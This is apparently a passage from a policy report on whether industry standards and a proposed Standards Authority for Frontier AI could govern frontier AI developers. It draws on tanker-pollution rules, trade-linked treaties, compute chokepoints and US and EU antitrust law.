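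Climate treaties have the same problem, which economists call leakage. If only some countries limit their emissions, heavy industry shifts to the others, and emissions there rise. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that fear of leakage was one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Canada and Japan then shared this fear and insisted on more generous accounting before they would ratify. Outsiders can therefore weaken a standard they had no part in setting, because the members relax it to keep up.

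The objection is strongest when outsiders serve much of the market, are close behind the members and need nothing the members control. Suppose an outside developer could earn $100 million a year worldwide, and following the standard would cost it $20 million. If buyers who insist on the standard account for 10% of those earnings, the developer stays outside, because losing them costs it only $10 million. If they account for 30%, it would lose $30 million, so it joins. But if it can cheaply make a certified version for those buyers and an uncertified one for everyone else, the standard changes only part of what it sells.

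### The rule tankers ignored and the one they followed

A common standard for shipping once looked hopeless, because an owner can register a ship in a country with lax rules and a captain can pollute where nobody is watching.

After delivering its oil, a tanker used to fill some of its empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. Oil left on the walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. An average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995). Together, tankers dumped a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

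An international treaty, MARPOL, addressed oil dumping by tankers with two kinds of rule. The first kind limited what a captain could discharge, including a cap per voyage of 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tons, the cap is less than 7 tons, so a captain who dumped 400 tons discharged about sixty times the limit. The second kind required equipment. Large tankers built after 1982, for example, needed separate ballast tanks, so that seawater never touched the oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

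The equipment looked like a worse deal than the discharge limits. Mitchell reports that separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. That saving mattered less to independent shipowners, who carried other people's oil. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping countries objected to the equipment.

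Captains widely ignored the discharge limits, but by 1991 more than 90% of tankers in every age group had the equipment the treaty required of them. In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell points out that both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and that owners had strong financial reasons to break either. He therefore attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

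To enforce the discharge limits, someone had to catch a ship in the act, often far out at sea, and in many cases only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. The equipment rule was easier to enforce because an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the right tanks, and the port could detain the ship if it didn't. In the compliance condition, the chance of detection was close to 1 and the loss was an idle tanker. The rule also made cheating harder. A captain could dump oil on any voyage, but an owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks had to find a shipyard willing to build an illegal ship.

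A powerful country also had to want the rule. Britain led the early efforts, which failed. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) credits the later success partly to the United States, which cared more about the problem than Britain and had much more influence. Shipping countries accepted the ballast tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. By 1981 the U.S. Coast Guard had a policy for boarding and inspecting foreign tankers as well as American ones.

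### When enough others have joined

Once some important ports require ballast tanks, a tanker without them is worth less because it can't go everywhere. Its value falls further with each port that adds the requirement. Companies that hire tankers also prefer ships that can go anywhere, so eventually even owners who rarely visit the strict ports order the tanks. Economists call this tipping. The main lesson of Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), whose cases include ocean pollution, is that a treaty must make it in countries' interests to change their behavior, rather than just tell them to.

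Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, models tipping through a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol did this for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Suppose there are N countries, and each can either spend an amount Y on reducing pollution or keep the money. Every unit spent brings a benefit of b to each country, and trade with each partner is worth g. If z other countries have joined, a country's payoff is:

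- if it joins: bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)
- if it stays out: bYz + Y − gz

Joining is at least as good when

z ≥ (N − 1)/2 + Y(1 − b)/(2g).

With 21 countries, Y = 10, b = 0.2 and g = 1, the tipping point is 14.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 14 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 42 | 30 |

Without the trade ban, a country is always better off by 8 if it stays out. With the ban, it is stable for every country to join, but also for none to join. If trade with each partner is worth less than 0.4, the last country won't join no matter how many others have.

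Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that linking trade to cooperation at best creates a coordination game, a category that includes the assurance game. A port loses little by turning away one tanker, but a country that stops trading with a large economy hurts itself. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible.

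### Standards that travel with exports

Buyers can spread a standard abroad without a treaty. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, if their country's main export markets had adopted it. A parts factory in Thailand, for example, might get certified to keep a Japanese customer. But in developing countries, this happened only through exports to countries with high incomes or high levels of education. Certificates were sometimes common in other export markets, but buyers there apparently didn't ask for them.

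Buyers who ask for a certificate also help it spread, whether or not it works. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* argues that pressure from importing countries helped spread Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. The programme's American members did not pollute less than comparable firms.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives governments a further reason to use international standards. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must generally base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's aim. If a rule follows the standard and has a legitimate aim such as safety, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise.

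In 2002, Peru used this agreement to defeat a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines", and Peru showed that such labels were enough to keep shoppers from being misled.

A strong international standard for AI would therefore help a country defend strict import rules, but an exporter could use a weak one to challenge them. A government that demanded dangerous-capability tests might have to explain why ISO 42001 was not enough. I think it would have a good answer, since ISO 42001 doesn't set a safety level for models. The agreement also may not apply when a company sells access to a model over the internet, because it covers goods and such access is probably a service.

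WTO rules can put pressure on countries to comply. After the United States lost a WTO case over its 2002 steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus. Barrett notes that President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses today can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

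### How far behind are the outsiders?

Of the developers outside the standard, Chinese companies that release open-weight models worry American developers most. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers.

Estimates of how far they lag vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to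 general ability, because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

An extra three months of testing would use up most of a four-month lead, but less than half of an eight-month one. Permanently slower progress would be worse because the lead would keep shrinking. If the members of a standard advanced at 80% of the outsiders' speed, a four-month lead would last 20 months and an eight-month lead would last 40. The lead might last longer in practice, because some outsiders train their models on the outputs of leading models and would have less to learn from if the leading developers slowed down.

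Developers outside the standard can take business without catching up to the leading models. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports an investor's view that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Safety work explains little of that gap. Even if it added 20% to the price of the expensive model, removing it would only reduce the gap from 50 times to about 42. A careful developer would lose most of these customers with or without the standard.

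Outsiders can also endanger the public before they catch up with the standard's members. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Even if a standard protected its members' sales from a model like this, the public could still be exposed to such attacks.

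### China's own standards and ISO's committee

Chinese developers are outside some Western standards, but they have standards of their own. A national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 document with numerical limits that two testers could check. For example, a developer could not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

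This is much closer to a performance standard than Europe's EN 18286 is, but it mainly concerns what a chatbot tells the public, including political content that breaches "core socialist values", as well as discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass and still be good at breaking into computers. China's cybersecurity standards committee also published a governance framework in 2025 that discusses weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is guidance. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally.

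American and Chinese experts already meet in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI that wrote ISO 42001. Each country has one vote, so neither can veto a text alone. The committee can agree on terms, management procedures and test methods, which would let laboratories in Shanghai and California compare results. It cannot inspect developers, punish them or make them follow a standard.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that oversees the ship-pollution treaty MARPOL, has 176 member countries, including nearly every state with a coast, according to the Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025). But the agency can't detain ships, and its rules on ballast tanks worked because ports enforced them. For AI, getting China and the United States onto the same committee is easier than getting a standard enforced.

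### Does AI have a port?

A port has power over a tanker because the tanker has to stop there, an inspector can see its equipment, and the port loses little by turning one ship away. Some of these conditions also hold in parts of the AI industry.

| Point of control | Who needs it? | What can it check? | How can an outsider avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Anyone training a very large model | Who buys them and how many | Smuggling, other chips or renting abroad |
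| Cloud services | Developers without enough computers of their own | How much computing a customer uses, and what it discloses | Its own data centre or a foreign cloud |
| App stores | Makers of phone apps | The app, and its maker's documents | A website |
| Corporate buyers | Developers that sell to businesses | Certificates and test results | Selling to less demanding customers |

Chips offer the most promising way to regulate a developer that sells nothing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Researchers favour this measure partly because computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The paper proposes audits above such a threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause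 development.

The threshold has to be low enough to cover outsiders who train capable models with relatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet the two models score similarly on Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Thresholds in the treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, and the lower the threshold, the more harmless projects inspectors have to examine.

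Chips are also harder to police than tankers, which helps developers outside the standard. A tanker keeps returning to port, but a chip may cross a border only once, and after that the seller can't easily see what it is being used to train. A cloud company can see more, but as a private gatekeeper it has conflicts of interest.

Large corporate and government buyers are the closest equivalent to the ports and customers that tipped the tanker market. If large banks, hospitals and governments demanded the same certificate, a Chinese developer that wanted their business would have reason to get it, just as exporters had reason to get certified under ISO 14001. For open-weight models, buyers could require whoever hosts the model to have it tested. These requirements would protect careful developers from losing these buyers to untested rivals, but they wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the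 weights.

Once a model's weights are public, no one can recall them, and users can often remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. Developers can make this harder by building in precautions before release, such as leaving dangerous biological information out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal, though users can still add the missing knowledge themselves. A standard could require such precautions, but only developers that wanted certification, or whose governments demanded it, would have reason to comply.

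A model that its developer uses only internally never reaches a buyer, but the developer usually sells other models. Buyers could refuse to buy those models unless an evaluator had confirmed that the developer also tests and monitors its unreleased models. Ports did something similar when they inspected ships' tanks to prevent pollution at sea.

Buyers can press OpenAI or Anthropic to follow a standard because both have large sales to lose. But Safe Superintelligence said when it was founded in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Until a company like that has something to sell, buyers have no influence over it, and only its investors, its suppliers of computing power and its government can make it follow a standard.

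## Could the AI companies' own standards body work, and is it lawful?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can start a standards body without waiting for Congress or their rivals, but they can't make a rival join. If they act together to force one to join, they may break antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to limit competition.

### What is confirmed and what is only reported

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would have federal oversight and get most of its funding from industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Developers would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass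 them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had begun talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

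Most other details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells that report in Chinese, the Authority would have four tasks:

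- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but it could assess them later if their models reached the threshold.

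Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was reportedly on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on it. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI from inside. If Barnes took the post, the Authority would have to keep her out of any decision about whether METR qualified as an auditor.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed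 creating their own standards body*. By early December, there was no public sign that the Authority had launched or settled its powers.

### What the Authority would lack

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. If a firm steers a retired couple into risky shares to earn a higher commission, FINRA can examine its records, fine it, suspend it or expel it. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm usually has to stop serving the public.

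The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and must approve the important ones. A firm can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, by federal law, if they deal with the public | No law requires it |
| Who reviews its rules? | The SEC | Nobody in government |
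| How can it punish? | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not disclosed |
| What does an expelled company lose? | Usually its right to deal with the public | Its membership, and any customers who insist on it |
| Who hears appeals? | The SEC, then a court | Not disclosed |
| Who governs it? | A board with more public than industry members | Not disclosed |
| Who pays for it? | Brokers | Probably AI companies |

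The Authority would resemble INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, but it would lack the insurer and federal regulator that give INPO much of its power. In the compliance condition, L would mainly be lost business from customers or insurers that demanded membership. If few demanded it, a member could ignore a bad test result and lose little.

The founders could give the Authority some power by contract, though only over developers that sign. Suppose each founder deposits $1 billion and forfeits it if caught skipping a required test. With a 25% chance of being caught, a company that skips the test has an expected loss of $250 million, which is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The deposit would have to be much larger to outweigh several weeks' lead over rivals. The contract would also need a long notice period, so that a company couldn't leave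 just before breaking the rules.

Legal powers do not guarantee strict enforcement either. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, complained that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional FINRA fine than to follow the rules. A consulting firm that advises lawyers in investment disputes found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers in the first year it could. The consultants thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

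The SEC oversees FINRA, but the Authority would probably depend on the same kind of industry funding with no agency overseeing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe". This would make it harder for a company that disliked a threshold to threaten to withhold its fees. The article also warns of a problem FINRA has not faced, which is that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies.

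Washington would probably need a new law to supply the missing oversight later. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them. That authority concerns securities markets, and I doubt it could extend to decisions about releasing AI models. The new law would also need to provide for government review. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that much power unchecked.

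One exchange is already using the SEC's existing process. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposals that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. A stock exchange can enforce its rules by delisting a company, but a developer that disliked these rules could list elsewhere.

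### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, five days after the report about the Authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists its four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

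President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg signed it and called it a start.

A White House task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the task force agreed with the six companies on December 3.

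| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

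Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor did anything useful, because the companies have set no date for the audits to finish. The promise of a board review is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by the deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

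The "minimum internal standards" are also not technical standards in the usual sense. The published commitment doesn't require the six companies to adopt the same standards, so a careful developer can still fall behind, as it can under the EU's code of practice. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the first deadline may pass before the Authority is ready to certify any.

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company whose false promises mislead customers, but a vague promise is hard to prove false.

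The accord does have one advantage over the planned Authority, which is that Meta and xAI have joined. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves important questions open. The two plans could also complement each other. If all six companies agreed to use the Authority's tests and hire only auditors it had certified, the accord's general promises would be much easier to compare.

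### Would the body protect the public or its founders?

Hassabis's proposal won support from people who seldom agree about AI. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI.

Their best argument is practical. The companies have the expertise to test these models and can pay for the computing power. Government capacity is uncertain, since CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. A voluntary body could try out tests, discard the bad ones and give Congress something better to write into law. Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests of its own.

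Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, accepted the practical case but called for a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, with independent audits. Microsoft has since gone further than Nadella's endorsement. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. Talking about safety tests does not make companies a cartel. But Gomez is right that it matters who writes the rules, as the steel companies showed when they packed a standards meeting to block approval of plastic conduit.

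李 reports similar fears that open-source developers might struggle to help set the standards. Three kinds of requirement could affect these developers very differently.

- **A fixed cost.** Suppose testing a model costs $5 million. A startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend a tenth of it on one test, while Anthropic earns that much in about 40 minutes.
- **A required method.** A standard might demand that the developer watch how customers use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, however harmless the model is.
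- **A required result.** A standard might limit how much a model can help an attacker who has $1,000 to spend on removing its safeguards. An open-weight model could pass if its training had left out the dangerous knowledge.

The third kind would still fail some open-weight models, but for a reason related to the danger. The second could exclude a safe model because its developer works differently from the founders. Hassabis's proposal would give small and open developers some protection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. It isn't clear whether the Authority will keep either protection.

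### A shared test and a shared pace

The main US antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most product standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose three developers agree on how to measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and each publishes its score. Customers learn something useful, and each company still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Now suppose the three agree that none will release a new model before June. This agreement limits supply, so customers lose the chance to buy a better model that one of the companies might have released in March.

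The defence that a delay makes everyone safer has a poor record in court. An engineers' professional society once banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the ban and refused a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". American courts mainly consider how an agreement affects competition, so the companies would find it hard to justify a delay as preventing harm to outsiders, which is the strongest reason for slowing AI.

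| Agreement between developers | How easy is it to defend? |
|---|---|
| Use the same test and publish the results | Easiest, because each company stays free to act on them as it likes |
| Award a certificate only to models that pass | Usually defensible if the criteria are objective and rivals can apply |
| Wait up to 30 days before release while testers work | Harder; the companies should show that the tests need that long |
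| Limit how fast capabilities grow, or pause together | Hardest, because it looks like an agreement to produce less |
| Do no more for safety than the standard requires | Very hard, because it stops companies from competing on safety |

An agreement not to exceed the standard would hurt a careful developer directly, and authorities have already pursued carmakers for similar agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An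 AI standard should therefore state plainly that members may exceed it.

Antitrust law also limits how a standards body can pressure outsiders. In the 1950s, the American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer called Radiant Burners said that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. It also said that its own burner was safe and that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that Radiant could sue.

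Google resembles those gas companies because it would help to run the Authority and also rents out the computers that other developers need. It would have a fairly good defence if it decided independently not to serve untested developers, but if the founders agreed that it should refuse them, a rival could call it a boycott. Yet such a refusal is one of the few things that could make a reckless developer take the Authority seriously.

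FINRA avoids much of this conflict through federal supervision. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that stock exchanges could fix commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. In 1963, the Court had held that the New York Stock Exchange broke antitrust law when it made its members cut a Texas dealer's telephone lines without giving a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. The Authority's lack of government oversight therefore makes it weaker and exposes it to more lawsuits.

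Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't give AI companies a defence under antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940 because no law had authorised the officials to give permission.

The agreements that would slow a race most are not the easiest to defend. In Gan's model, extra safety work lost part of its benefit when nothing limited speed. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would address this, but a private body is poorly placed to organise one.

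### What the acts of 1993 and 2004 protect

A company that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the harm it caused. If an illegal agreement costs 5 million subscribers $20 each, the loss is $100 million and the companies owe $300 million. Two federal laws reduce this risk for some kinds of cooperation.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which widened a 1984 law, covers joint ventures for research, testing and production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins a case over the notified activities can recover only the actual loss, which is $100 million in the example.

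This law could cover the three companies' joint work on building shared tests or studying how models deceive their evaluators. But it generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. It almost certainly wouldn't cover a promise to train models more slowly.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives similar protection to organisations that write standards, including when they interpret a standard or check products against it. If this law had existed and ASME had filed a notice, ASME might have faced only single damages for its letter about Hydrolevel's boiler device. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of its participants, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. The law takes these conditions from the White House budget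 office's 1998 circular on standards.

A body in which three companies made all the decisions would have trouble meeting them. To qualify, the Authority would probably have to admit competitors such as Cohere and Meta, and people who don't work for AI developers. The law therefore gives the founders a financial reason to make these changes, which their critics want.

The 2004 act does not protect the founders themselves, because its definition of a standards organisation excludes the parties who take part in it. If a court found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the Authority to exclude a rival, the Authority might owe single damages while the companies still owed triple. They could try to bring some of their joint work under the 1993 act, which protects the partners in a research venture, but the parts of the Authority that judge other companies' models don't fit easily into such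 a venture.

### How European law differs

The companies would also have to follow EU competition law, because they sell in Europe. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a standard normally raises no problem if it meets four conditions:

1. Any competitor in the affected market can take part.
2. The procedure is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with the standard.
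4. Everyone can use it on fair terms.

The third condition is a problem for the Authority because a standard that members may ignore does little to help a careful developer. A binding standard isn't automatically illegal, but the companies would have to examine its effects more closely. The guidelines do let sustainability standards bind the companies that choose to join, as long as each may exceed the standard. They define sustainability broadly, but it is uncertain whether preventing an AI catastrophe would count.

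EU law also allows some agreements that restrict competition if their benefits outweigh the harm. Among other conditions, customers in the affected market must receive a fair share of those benefits. Benefits to society as a whole can count if the people who receive them largely overlap with those customers. This would help a developer defend measures against a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would threaten its customers along with everyone else. The developer would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and left enough competition.

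### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by speaking in favour of slowing down AI development. The case rests on public statements, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

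Anyone who sues the companies under antitrust law for coordinating will have to prove that they made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies, that showing competitors acted alike is not enough. For example, one chief executive might say that the industry should slow down, and another might agree, without either promising to do anything. Companies may also jointly ask the government to make them all slow down, because the law protects lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition.

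The lawsuit still has some chance. In 2016 a judge let passengers pursue a case against four large airlines, partly because executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", which means limiting the number of seats on sale. The chatbot subscribers could argue that the private talks about a standards body gave the companies an opportunity to make a deal. They would also have to show that the deal made them pay more or receive a worse service.

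The suit gives a careful developer a reason to keep records. Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November, after its chief executive called for an industry slowdown. A company may legally delay its own model for its own reasons, and documents showing that it wanted time to improve security would help prove that it had not made a deal with rivals. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because it can look like an invitation to make such a deal.

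### An exemption or guidance?

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. They may have different work in mind. Companies can already do a lot of joint testing under existing law, but an agreement on the pace of AI development would need much firmer legal protection.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption can outlast the reason for it. Congress gave insurers a broad one in 1945 and removed most of it for health insurers only in 2021. It would also be hard to write an exemption for "safety" that companies couldn't use to discuss prices or release dates.

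Guidance is quicker, and there is a good precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing information about cyberattacks, if the sharing was properly designed. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. If the three companies did this before launching the Authority, they would learn which of its proposed powers worried the government.

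However, guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it. This is the best argument for changing the law. Congress could make a small change by extending the 2004 act's limit on damages to companies that take part in an open safety standard. Those companies would still have to pay for any harm they caused, and the standard would have to remain open to their rivals.

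An agreement on pace would need more than that. The Defense Production Act could be a model. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The US government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. It is unclear whether a slowdown in AI would qualify, and officials would have to approve the plan and monitor the meetings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could instead jointly ask Congress for a limit on every frontier developer, including those that had refused to join their Authority.
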